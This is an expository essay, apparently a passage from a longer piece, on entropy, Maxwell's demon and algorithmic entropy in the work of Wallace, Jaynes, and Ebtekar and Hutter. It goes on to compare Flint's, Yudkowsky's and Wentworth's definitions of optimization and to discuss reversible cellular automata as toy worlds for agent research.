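Wallace emphasizes control more than knowledge, treating thermodynamics as a theory of what an agent can do to a system. He uses a coarse-graining to represent which details the agent's operations can't respond to. Suppose all N molecules of a gas happen to be in one half of a box. This is useless to an agent that can only change the volume slowly and wait for equilibrium, but an agent that can quickly insert a partition can trap the gas and let it expand against a piston. The gas has N bits less entropy under the second agent's coarse-graining than under the first's. Wallace thinks there is a fact about which value suits a given agent, but not about which value is correct.

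The law that entropy doesn't decrease is therefore relative to a coarse-graining, and an agent with finer control can break it. In a realistic version of the argon story, an agent that can separate chlorine isotopes can cool two boxes of chlorine in a way that seems impossible to anyone who can't separate them. In another example, the spin echo, tiny nuclear magnets start out aligned, then turn at slightly different rates until their overall magnetization disappears and they seem to have reached equilibrium. A suitable pulse reverses the process and the magnetization returns. Jaynes concludes that the second law needs the condition that the system starts from complete thermal equilibrium.

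But two other versions of the second law don't mention entropy. Kelvin's rules out a repeatable process whose only effect is to turn heat from a single bath into work, and Clausius's rules out one whose only effect is to move heat from a colder bath to a hotter one. Wallace derives both from reversible dynamics, for agents with any degree of control. Reversible operations on a bath in equilibrium can't lower its average energy, so an agent must use up something else to do so, such as a blank memory. Wallace points out that a memory in a known state is at zero temperature by his definition, so measuring a system and acting on the result is a roundabout way of running a heat engine between the system and a very cold object.

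The whifnium trick obeys these limits because it works only once. Separating the mixed argon again takes at least 1.7 kJ.

Wallace calls the Kelvin and Clausius statements absolute, and they hold for every coarse-graining. However, they apply only to heat baths, which by definition start in an equilibrium distribution. A glass of water isn't a heat bath to an agent that knows every molecule's state, though it can be one to other agents. Wallace leaves open whether the equilibrium distribution expresses an agent's ignorance or the bath's quantum entanglement with its surroundings.

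### An entropy for individual states

Daniel C finds it odd that entropy should depend on an onlooker's beliefs. A demon with a finite memory can absorb only as many bits as its blank space can hold. If an onlooker adopts a new probability distribution over the memory's states, the memory's Shannon entropy changes, but the demon doesn't gain any space. Daniel C concludes that the capacity to optimize must be an objective feature of the memory's actual state.

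Boltzmann's entropy, the logarithm of the volume of the cell that contains the microstate, is a candidate for such a measure. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) argues that away from equilibrium this is the quantity that corresponds to thermodynamic entropy, because it is a property of an individual system rather than of a distribution. But Boltzmann's entropy can fall without a compensating increase elsewhere. Suppose a cell contains 2^1,000,000 microstates, and a reversible law takes each one to a separate cell that contains only one microstate. In every run, Boltzmann's entropy falls from a million bits to zero, because the formula doesn't count the million bits needed to specify which cell the system ends up in.

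Algorithmic entropy counts the label as well. Ebtekar and Hutter use a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács:

S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x).

Here x is the cell that contains the microstate, written as a string of bits, and π(x) is the cell's volume. K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program, given enough time and memory) print x and stop. In the example, nearly all the final cells have a K of about a million bits, so the algorithmic entropy hardly changes.

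A short program can print a million zeros or the first million binary digits of √2, so K is at most a few thousand bits for either string. Most strings have no such short program. No valid program is the beginning of another, so there are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs of n − k bits or less. The fraction of n-bit strings that can be compressed by k bits or more is therefore less than 2^(−k), which is under one in a million for 20 bits. If a thousand numbered bricks lie in numerical order, a short program can print the order. Nearly every other order needs a program of about 8,500 bits, as many as Shannon's formula gives for a random order.

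Either term in the definition can dominate, depending on how the cells are chosen. If each cell corresponds to a hundred readings of quantities such as temperature and pressure, each to twelve digits, the readings fit in about 4,000 bits. K(x) is then negligible next to the 10²⁶ bits of entropy in a glass of water, and S(x) is practically Boltzmann's entropy. If the cells are instead tiny and of equal size, we can set their volume to 1, and S(x) equals K(x).

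### How it relates to Shannon's entropy

Shannon's entropy is the average of algorithmic entropy for someone who already knows the distribution. Let K(x|μ) be the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer gets the distribution μ for free. Then

H(μ) = ⟨K(X|μ)⟩,

up to a constant that doesn't depend on μ. This is because the best code for states drawn from μ gives state x about log₂[1/μ(x)] bits, and the average of that is H(μ). Adding the average of log₂ π(x) to both sides extends the relation to cells of unequal volume.

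For an equilibrium gas, the two entropies nearly agree even for a single state, because the distribution has a short description and almost every state drawn from it is typical. Ebtekar and Hutter give three cases in which they disagree:

- Someone knows a complicated state x exactly. The distribution then puts all its probability on x, so H is zero, but K(x) is still large. The known hot water is an example.
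- A robot tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. A calculation from Shannon's entropy predicts about half a charge of work. That is correct on average, but the robot will in fact have either a full charge or none.
- The distribution misses a pattern in x. If an engineer treats a memory that contains the digits of √2 as a million random bits, a good compression program will seem to break the second law.

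They conclude that algorithmic entropy determines how much work can be extracted from an individual state, while Shannon entropy determines the average for someone who knows the distribution in advance.

### Why algorithmic entropy seldom falls

Suppose a reversible law f takes state x to state y, and all cells have volume 1. Anyone who has y and f can run the law backwards to recover x. A program for y and a program for f therefore make up a program for x, apart from a few bits to join them:

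K(x) ≤ K(y) + K(f) + constant.

If the law has a short description, K can't fall by much. Running the law forwards gives the same limit on how much K can rise. Large increases in K therefore require randomness, which in classical physics comes from ignoring the detail within cells. Each random bit can raise K by at most one bit.

For a Markovian coarse-graining, which makes the next cell depend only on the present one, Ebtekar and Hutter derive a general second law from a theorem by Leonid Levin. With a probability greater than 1 − δ, the fall in algorithmic entropy from time s to time t satisfies

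S(x at s) − S(x at t) < K(t − s) + log₂(1/δ) + constant.

The term log₂(1/δ) allows for lucky accidents. The term K(t − s) accounts for the possibility that a system may return to a simple state after a complicated length of time, as Poincaré's recurrence theorem predicts. Both terms are tiny in practice. Counted in Planck units, the smallest that physicists commonly use, any duration up to the age of the universe takes at most about 219 bits to describe. Even if we set δ to 2^(−1,000), the two terms add up to only 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ J/K.

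### The demon and the last copy

This law also covers a Maxwell's demon that meets one particular state, without any probability distribution. Let x be a patternless string of a million bits that describes the subsystem, and let the demon's memory start blank. The demon copies x and then uses the copy to clear the subsystem:

(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0).

The memory comes first in each pair. Algorithmic mutual information has the same form as Shannon's, with K in place of H: I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y). The table leaves out the few hundred bits that the programs might take up.

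| State | K of memory | K of subsystem | Mutual information | K of both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, x) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| (x, x) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| (x, 0) | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| (0, 0), out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The demon can remove the second copy of x because that copy adds almost nothing to the total. A program that prints x once can easily be changed to print it twice.

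The step from (x, 0) to (0, 0) would remove the last copy of x. A rule that did this for every x would merge 2^1,000,000 states into one, which reversible dynamics forbids. A rule for one particular x can be reversible. For example, a machine could flip exactly the memory bits that are 1 in x. But then the machine's design contains x, so the memory didn't hold the last copy, and K(f) in the inequality above would be about a million bits.

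If a short program p outputs x, the demon can clear x. It runs p to make a second copy of x, keeping a record of the intermediate steps, and uses this copy to clear the original. Then it runs the computation backwards, which removes the second copy and the record and leaves only p.

Ebtekar and Hutter also show that if a demon records a partial measurement m of state x and then changes x to y, K(x) − K(y) is at most the mutual information between m and x, apart from small corrections. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem sets the same limit on average for a controller whose individual actions can't reduce entropy.

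### Compressing memory and waste

An agent with a compressible memory can absorb more entropy than its blank bits alone could hold. Suppose a demon has a million bits of memory, of which 100,000 are blank, and its 900,000 bits of records can be compressed to 300,000. Lossless compression never maps two different records to the same one, so in principle a reversible computer can do it without producing entropy. After compression, the demon has 700,000 blank bits and can absorb seven times as much entropy as before.

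Patterns in the subsystem help in the same way. If a supplier has stacked a thousand bricks in exactly the reverse of the order a crew needs, a crew that notices the reversal can record the arrangement in a short note, while one that overlooks it needs about 8,500 bits. Daniel C points out that the algorithmic entropy of a subsystem is both the least memory an agent needs to absorb the subsystem's state and the least knowledge it needs to clear the subsystem without using more memory.

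The agent must compress its records before erasing them, because once the heat has spread through the air, the pattern in the records is lost among the motions of countless molecules and the agent can't use it. At 300 K, clearing the demon's 900,000 bits one by one releases at least 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ J of heat, while compressing them first reduces this minimum to 0.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ J. Without compression, the surroundings gain at least 900,000 bits of entropy although the records contained only 300,000, so the process produces at least 600,000 bits of new entropy.

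### Beliefs as physical correlations

An agent can't use knowledge that isn't stored anywhere. Daniel C argues that beliefs must have a physical form in the agent, and that the mutual information between this form and the subsystem is an objective fact. This explains why an onlooker's beliefs about a demon's memory seem to affect what the demon can do. An onlooker who learns what the memory contains has stored a record correlated with it, and could use that record to help clear it.

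Confidence alone doesn't help someone clear a string of bits. Suppose two engineers are each certain that they know a million-bit string. One has the correct list of bits, and the other has an unrelated list. Both engineers' beliefs have zero Shannon entropy, but only the correct list has mutual information with the string, so only the first engineer can use a list to clear it. If the second performs the same operation, the result is another string that is just as complicated.

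This helps reconcile the two accounts of the hot water. Jaynes would say that the water's entropy is zero for the agent that knows every molecule and 1.2 × 10²⁶ bits for everyone else. Ebtekar and Hutter would assign the water about 1.2 × 10²⁶ bits in either case. They would assign about as many to the informed agent's memory, but nearly all of those bits are shared with the water. They treat K(x|m), the complexity of x for someone who has the record m, as a subjective entropy, and K(x) as the objective one. Both accounts imply the same amount of work for an agent with enough control. They differ in whether they count the agent's memory as part of the situation or as the point of view for describing it.

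### How objective is algorithmic entropy?

K(x) depends on the computer that runs the programs. A program for one computer will run on another through an interpreter, so the values of K for the two computers differ by at most the length of the interpreter. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a pair of computers so different that the interpreters take up 12 gibibytes, far more than any practical interpreter they know of. Even then, the entropy of any system would differ between the two computers by no more than 10⁻¹² J/K.

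That is negligible next to the 1,120 J/K of a glass of water, but it corresponds to about 10¹¹ bits, far more than the 300,000 bits of ten thousand scattered bricks. Real interpreters are much shorter, but even one of a few hundred bits makes K meaningless for the three-part toy house. One could also build a particular complicated string into the computer, which would make that string count as simple. To exclude this, Ebtekar and Hutter require the computer's control unit to be microscopic, so that it has no room for hidden data. They hope to make this argument rigorous in future work.

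Someone also has to choose the coarse-graining, which is how the states are divided into groups. Jaynes rejected proofs of the second law based on coarse-graining, because the increase in entropy comes from that choice. Ebtekar and Hutter restrict the choice to Markovian coarse-grainings, which depend on the dynamics rather than on anyone's knowledge. For most states, a finer division gives nearly the same entropy, since the larger K makes up for the smaller volume. The choice can matter in a spin echo, where the magnets still have a hidden order.

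No program can compute K for every string. Any program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most the program's length, but a shorter one might exist. No method can prove large lower bounds on K either. If one could, a short program could use it to search for a string whose K was provably above a million bits and print the first one it found. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts the proof. An agent can therefore discover that its memory is compressible, but it can never prove that a large memory is full of incompressible data.

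Ebtekar and Hutter argue that a second law can hold only if no one can prove that a particular state has high entropy. If another measure of entropy allowed such proofs, a short program could find a state with high entropy by that measure. An agent could then use the program to clear the state, just as the demon cleared a string with a short program. The measure would fall by a large amount, so it couldn't obey a second law. In practice, one can still estimate K from a distribution, because most states drawn from it have a K close to the value given by Shannon's formula.

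Limited computing power is a more serious problem for the claim that K measures what an agent can do. Suppose a cipher turns a random 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. Their K is at most a few thousand bits, enough for the key and the cipher's program, so an agent could in principle compress them almost completely. If the only way to do so is to try every key, a machine that tests 10¹⁸ keys per second would need up to about 4 × 10⁵¹ years. For any real agent without the key, the million bits take up as much memory as truly random ones, and clearing them releases as much heat.

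Limits on observers' computing power are also part of the modern case that entropy depends on the observer. Quanta Magazine notes that entropy would stay constant for a computer that could track every particle in the universe, whereas real observers have to rely on averages. The same limits apply to stored data, as in the cipher example. The key has at most 256 bits of mutual information with the string, yet an agent with the key can clear all million bits by running the cipher forwards and then backwards.

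## What optimization can mean when information is conserved

Reversible dynamics can't turn many states of the whole world into few, so a definition of optimization has to specify which part of the world narrows, or explain why narrowing isn't what matters. Alex Flint, Eliezer Yudkowsky and John Wentworth have proposed definitions that handle this constraint differently.

### Basins and targets

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as a physically closed system that contains both the thing that steers and the thing being steered. The system tends to evolve into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The builders in their closed chamber are an example, because they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't fit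 the definition, because moving one ball changes where the balls come to rest.

One of Flint's examples is a computer program that finds the square root of 2. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.004x(x² − 2),

which is a small step downhill on the function (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites x with, say, 3 while the program is running, it still ends at √2. (Flint allows any number as the initial guess, but the basin is smaller than that, since −1 leads to −√2.) Near √2, each step shrinks the error by 1.6 per cent, so x loses one bit of information about its earlier value roughly every 43 steps. An ordinary computer releases that bit as heat.

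A reader of the essay objected that no closed physical system fits the definition. Counting microstates supports the objection, because under a reversible law two different microstates never evolve into the same one. A closed system therefore can't move all of a basin's microstates into a target with fewer microstates at the same moment, even briefly.

Flint considers a related objection, that any sealed chamber eventually runs out of power and decays into a uniform gas. To address it, Flint suggests either assuming an external power source or requiring the system to stay on course only up to some time limit. Neither change resolves the counting argument, which applies to any length of time. A power source also helps only if the entropy has somewhere to go, so Thomas Kwa, in the comments on the essay, suggested adding an entropy sink, into which a system that optimizes by X bits must put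 at least X bits of entropy. This agrees with the accounting identity if the parts start out independent.

The definition still applies in a closed system if the target constrains only some of the variables. Suppose the crew of the toy house starts with three blank memory coins. The basin then contains eight joint microstates, one for each state of the house. The target "the house is in state 111" also contains eight, one for each state of the memory, and the crew's reversible procedure maps the basin one-to-one onto the target. The number of possible house states falls from eight to one, while the number of possible joint microstates stays at eight. In general, if everything outside the house has n possible states and starts in one of r of them, n must be at least 8r, which means the rest of the world needs 3 bits of unused capacity.

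The answer then depends on which variables we count. Another reader asked whether a metal bar is an optimizer, since nearly any distribution of temperature along it evens out. In a toy version, the bar has 100 packets of heat, each in the left or right half, and its temperature profile is the number on the left. The temperature is roughly even when that number is between 40 and 60. This is a small target among profiles, only 21 of the 101 possible, but it covers 96 per cent of the 2¹⁰⁰ microstates. Flint counts microstates for the universe as a whole. States near maximum entropy make up almost the entire basin, so the universe is at most an extremely weak optimizing system.

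### Beating a default

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from an agent's preferences instead of a target set. We take the outcome that the agent achieved and find the probability that an outcome at least as good would have occurred by default. The optimization power in bits is

log₂[1/P(an outcome at least as good)].

Suppose the crew prefers to have more parts of the toy house in place, and all eight states are equally likely by default.

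| Parts in place | States at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 bits |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 7 of 8 | 0.19 bits |
| 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 bits |

Yudkowsky explains how optimization fits with the second law by imagining a switch that will either save or destroy the world. Nobody knows its position, and an agent forces it to the one that saves the world. The agent must put a bit of entropy elsewhere, such as into a photon of waste heat. Nobody cares about the photon, so the entropy of the things that matter has fallen although the total hasn't. Yudkowsky argues that the second law would rule out optimization if our preferences didn't separate the things we care about from everything else.

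Counting gives a more exact limit. Suppose the whole world has N microstates, all equally likely by default, and B of them are possible at the start. A reversible law takes these to B different final microstates. Even the least preferred of those has at least B microstates that rank as high as it does, counting itself, so the agent can't guarantee more than

log₂(N/B) bits.

For the toy house and its blank memory, N is 64 and B is 8, so the limit is 3 bits, which the crew reaches. If all 64 microstates are possible at the start, the limit is zero. These results hold for any preferences, so Yudkowsky's claim is too strong as a matter of counting. But in practice, an agent that cared about every microstate would have to control each molecule of the air its work warmed. The crew can ignore the air and leave the memory coins in any state.

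A high score isn't always evidence of an optimizer. One reader pointed out that if any optimizer present would score at least 100 bits, a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces such a score only once in 1,024 tries. The score also doesn't account for how many attempts the agent needed.

We could also make any outcome look impressive by choosing the preferences after seeing it. If 30 coin tosses give some random-looking string, we could claim that a mind wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that assuming a mind with certain goals has to shorten the total description of what we observe. Here the description gets no shorter, because naming the string as the goal takes about 30 bits, as many as the assumption saves. *Defining optimization*, a short overview of the problem, likewise treats these trivial targets as something a good definition should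 clarify but not a serious threat.

### Shorter descriptions

An efficient code uses about log₂[1/M(x)] bits to describe a state x that has probability M(x). Normally M is someone's best estimate of how the world is. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, instead lets M describe the world as the agent would like it to be. To optimize is then to reduce the average number of bits that this code needs. If μ is the actual distribution, that average is

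L = Σ μ(x) log₂[1/M(x)] = H(μ) + D(μ‖M).

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(μ‖M) = Σ μ(x) log₂[μ(x)/M(x)]. It measures how far μ is from M and is never negative.

Minimizing L, the expected number of bits needed to describe the state under a model M, is equivalent to maximizing expected utility. Given a utility u(x) for each of finitely many states, we can define M(x) = 2^u(x)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then L = log₂ Z − ⟨u⟩, so each bit saved is one unit of expected utility gained. With infinitely many states, Z may be infinite, as it is when u is the number of paperclips in the world and that number has no limit. We can still say how many more bits one state needs than another.

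If the utility of the toy house is the number of parts in place, Z is 27. A finished house takes log₂(27/8), or 1.75 bits, to describe, and a house with nothing in place takes 4.75 bits. The crew doesn't care what is in its memory, so M assigns equal probability to all eight memory states, which adds 3 bits to every description.

| Quantity | Before building | After building |
|---|---|---|
| H(house) | 3 bits | 0 bits |
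| H(house, memory) | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Divergence of house and memory from M | 3.25 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Average description length of both | 6.25 bits | 4.75 bits |

The joint entropy can't change, so the whole improvement comes from reducing the divergence. Wentworth concludes that when thermodynamics fixes the entropy, maximizing utility means making the world's distribution as close as possible to M.

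This conclusion holds only if entropy is fixed. For the house alone, entropy falls by 3 bits while divergence from M rises from 0.25 to 1.75 bits. The finished house is less like M than the random one was, because M gives unfinished houses 19/27 of the probability. The description still gets shorter, because entropy falls by more than divergence rises.

### Narrowing without success

Suppose a subsystem has eight states and the agent wants it to be in state 1.

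| Start | End | Entropy removed | Does the agent get state 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to be in any state | State 1 | 3 bits | Yes |
| Equally likely to be in any state | State 5 | 3 bits | No |
| Certainly in state 5 | State 1 | 0 bits | Yes |
| Certainly in state 1 | Equally likely to be in any state | −3 bits | Only one time in eight |

An agent can therefore remove all the entropy and still miss its target, or reach the target without removing any. Yudkowsky's measure handles both cases well if the default is uniform and the other seven states are equally bad. State 1 then scores 3 bits and state 5 scores zero, wherever the subsystem started. But if the default is that the subsystem stays where it is, moving it from a known state 5 to state 1 scores infinitely many bits, because the default probability of state 1 is zero.

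The last row is a failure for this agent but would be a success for someone who wants thorough mixing. A card player who shuffles a deck, for example, wants its entropy to rise. No utility function over individual orders of the cards can express this goal, because expected utility is an average over the possible orders, so some single order always does at least as well as a random one. The utility function has to depend on something besides the order of the cards, such as whether an opponent guesses the next card.

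Stirring milk into coffee is different, because a single arrangement can be evenly mixed, and nearly all arrangements are, as in the toy bar. If the default is uniform and gives even mixing a probability of 96 per cent, stirring scores only 0.05 bits. If the default is instead what the milk would do by itself in ten seconds, and it would mix that well only once in a thousand times, stirring scores about 10 bits.

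Someone who thinks optimization always involves narrowing can reply that moving the subsystem from a known state 5 to state 1 also involves narrowing. The agent's policy is to go back four places. If the agent used this policy without knowing the starting state, the subsystem would keep its 3 bits of entropy. The policy reaches state 1 because it fits the starting state, and something must have made it fit.

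To see the hidden correlation, suppose that the start s varies from case to case, and that the agent always arrives with the policy "go back s − 1 places". The policy then plays the same role as the memory of the well-informed demon. It has 3 bits of mutual information with the subsystem, and the move uses them up, which is one of the three routes that Daniel C describes. The entropy seemed to be zero only because our description already included what the agent knew. (A list of eight policies, one for each start, is a model in the sense of the good regulator theorem.)

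This reply works if the start could have been different. If the bricks for a job always arrive at spot 5, neither the start nor the policy varies, so by Shannon's definition they have no mutual information. The reply also doesn't change the other rows of the table. The entropy removed measures how much uncertainty about the start the agent had to overcome, and we need a separate standard to judge whether the result was any good.

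Under Flint's definition, by contrast, a system that goes to state 5 from every start is optimizing for state 5, whatever the agent wanted. A fixed policy that works only from state 5 isn't optimizing, because its basin is a single state, no larger than its target.

### Balls, livers and bottle caps

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley fits Flint's definition because it gets there from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way. Flint calls this a weak degree of optimization and compares it with a valley that also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot could lift the ball over a barrier, so the combined system withstands more kinds of disturbance. But it is also vulnerable in new ways. A tiny change to the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, whereas a microscopic change would not normally alter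 where the ball ends up without the robot. *Defining optimization* also counts such simple systems as optimizers, but describes agents as the more interesting kind.

The ball settles only because of friction. Without it, the ball would roll up the far side to the height where it started. A 1-kilogram ball that comes to rest one metre lower releases 9.8 J of heat. At 300 K, this raises the entropy of the surroundings by 0.033 J/K, or 3.4 × 10²¹ bits. Narrowing the ball's position from anywhere along 100 metres to within a millimetre removes only about 17 bits.

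Bottle caps are a harder case for definitions that rely on a default. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan criticizes the idea that a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is much higher than it would be without the system, or with the system doing something random. A bottle cap would count as an optimizer by this definition, because water stays in a bottle far more reliably with a cap than without one. Suppose half a litre of water would otherwise evaporate and spread through a 50-cubic-metre room. Each molecule would have 100,000 times as much space, so keeping it in the bottle narrows its position by about 17 bits. The total is nearly 3 × 10²⁶ bits, compared with 300,000 for ten thousand scattered bricks.

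Filan concedes that the cap doesn't refute Yudkowsky's full account, because the cap is more simply described as "a rigid object of a certain shape" than as "an optimizer". The human liver is a better counterexample. It is hard to describe simply, and its owner's bank balance would be much lower without it, but it isn't optimizing the bank balance.

Flint excludes the bottle cap because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is as large as the basin. A molecule placed outside also shows no tendency to go back in. The cap prevents entropy from rising but doesn't lower it, and it needs no information about the water. Flint counts a person earning money in an economy as an optimizing system, but rejects the question of whether the liver is the part that optimizes, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

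The comparison with a default can also fail in the opposite direction. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go fairly well while the Go master Shin Jinseo stands unnoticed in the background, ready to take over if Filan plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would make a win more likely, but Filan is clearly not trying to lose. A reader replied that if winning is Filan's only goal, not letting Shin play is a shortcoming. But Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, and the comparison ignores this.

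Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that one could tell whether a program optimizes without running it. Basins, scores against a default, and entropy accounting don't provide such a definition.

### Dummy variables

A reader of Flint's essay found that we can inflate the basin by adding any number of dummy variables to a system's description and stipulating that the dynamics set them all to zero at every step. With 1,000 dummy bits, the basin becomes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large while the target stays the same size, so even a trivial system looks like a powerful optimizer.

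Under reversible dynamics, setting 1,000 random dummy bits to zero moves 1,000 bits of entropy elsewhere, so the full description must include something that receives that entropy. If nothing does, the dynamics aren't reversible. If the dynamics instead leave the dummy bits alone, the basin and the target grow by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

But reversibility doesn't completely remove the problem. The same reader mentions a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. If the variable has a million bits, the program narrows the memory by up to a million bits and exports that much entropy, yet the task is no harder than clearing one bit a million times. The reader suggests choosing the simplest description of the possible states, or asking how many other systems would reach the same target. Both suggestions add a standard of simplicity or difficulty that doesn't come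 from entropy.

### Steering in a finite world

A finite reversible world can never enter a set of states that it cannot leave, even if the set constrains only some variables. Suppose the world never leaves a target set T once it is there. The law then takes each state in T to a state in T, and because the law is reversible, it takes no two states to the same one. Since T is finite, every state in T already has a predecessor in T, so no state outside T can lead into it.

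For example, if a storm randomizes one part of the finished toy house every night, each repair uses up a blank coin, and a finite world has a limited number of them. By Poincaré's recurrence theorem, the world will eventually return to its starting condition, including the blank coins, but the crew can't make this happen at will.

Averaged over all starting microstates, steering does not make a finished house more likely. If all microstates are equally likely at the start, they are equally likely at every later time, so the probability that the house is finished is always exactly one-eighth, the fraction of microstates in which it is finished. Histories in which the house stays finished for a long time, such as those that begin with a blank memory, must be balanced by others in which it is finished less than one-eighth of the time.

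Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, concludes in the comments on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022) that long-term optimization is impossible in such a world, because it visits all accessible states equally often. A reader objects that an optimizer can choose the start, which determines which states are accessible. The two claims are compatible, because the world repeats a loop of states and the start determines which loop. Suppose a law leaves state 1 unchanged and takes states 2 to 8 around a loop. A world that starts in state 1 stays there, and a world that starts anywhere else never reaches it, so the start can have a permanent effect. But the agent's own actions are part of the loop, so it can't use them to move the world to a better loop.

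If the law instead takes all eight states around one loop, the world reaches state 1 from every start but immediately leaves it. Flint's time limit solves this problem. Under it, a system can count as optimizing if it is in the target during some agreed period from most starts in its basin, which requires a large enough target. *Defining optimization* similarly suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a system's path, since the paths of many physical systems eventually spread over all the states available to them.

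An infinite world has no such restriction. Suppose the states are the integers and the law adds 1 at each step. This law is reversible, and from any negative start the world eventually enters the set 0, 1, 2, … and never leaves. The set has room for a new arrival because the law moves every state already in it up by 1, which frees 0. Similarly, an agent that could send its waste heat ever further into infinite empty space might never run out of room for it, though it would still need a supply of usable energy.

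### Agents in reversible automata

Toy worlds let researchers study agents without all the detail of real physics. A popular choice is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton invented by John Conway. Altair lists several alignment researchers who have used it to study optimization and agency. Each cell in a grid is either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules are simple and deterministic, but they can carry out any computation. Any agent in this world is made of the same kind of cells as its surroundings.

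However, the Game of Life is irreversible. Altair notes that objects in it often vanish, that most collisions destroy both objects, and that it has no obvious conservation laws. Altair therefore suggests using reversible automata instead, since the laws of physics appear to be reversible, at least to an extremely good approximation.

One example Altair names is the Single Rotation rule, which divides the grid into two-by-two blocks. If a block contains exactly one live cell, that cell moves one place clockwise within the block. All other blocks stay the same. The block boundaries then shift one cell horizontally and one vertically for the next step, and shift back after it. We can undo each step by rotating anticlockwise within the same blocks, so the rule never merges two patterns. It also preserves the number of live cells.

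Suppose we choose 100 spots on an otherwise dead board, four cells apart in each direction, and toss a coin to decide whether each is live. The board has 100 bits of entropy. In the Game of Life, every live cell dies at the first step for lack of neighbours and no new cell appears, so all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns become the same empty board. Under the Single Rotation rule, each live cell moves around a small square and returns to its spot after four steps, so the board keeps its 100 bits.

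Because the Game of Life is irreversible, an agent in it might clear an area without putting the contents anywhere. Someone studying such agents could easily miss that agents in a reversible world need blank memory or somewhere to put waste. They also need the world to start in an ordered state, because a completely random board stays completely random under a reversible rule.

Altair also shows how reversibility makes some facts easy to prove. Suppose two spaceships, which are patterns that travel across the board, collide on an otherwise empty board where dead regions stay dead. Some live cells must eventually leave the area of the collision, however large we draw it. If they all stayed, the board would eventually repeat a pattern, because a finite area has only finitely many possible patterns. Under a reversible rule, a pattern that repeats in the future must also have repeated throughout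 the past. The live cells would then always have been in that area, which is impossible because the spaceships came from far away.

Reversibility alone doesn't give a toy world all the features of physics. For example, some reversible rules don't preserve the number of live cells. Readers also raised the problem of relativity. A real object can move at many speeds without changing its internal structure, but only certain patterns in a cellular automaton can move at all. Altair replied that reversibility seems more relevant because it matters in everyday situations, while the effects of special relativity don't. But another reader pointed out that Galileo's older principle of relativity, under which everything in a steadily moving train behaves as it would at rest, is just as much a part of everyday life.

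Another suggestion was to use continuous automata such as Lenia, in which cells can have any value between 0 and 1. Researchers can search these for interesting patterns by gradient descent, the method Flint's program uses to find √2, and have already found robust patterns that resemble agents. But Lenia's standard rule isn't reversible, because it merges different states when it replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below 0 with 0.
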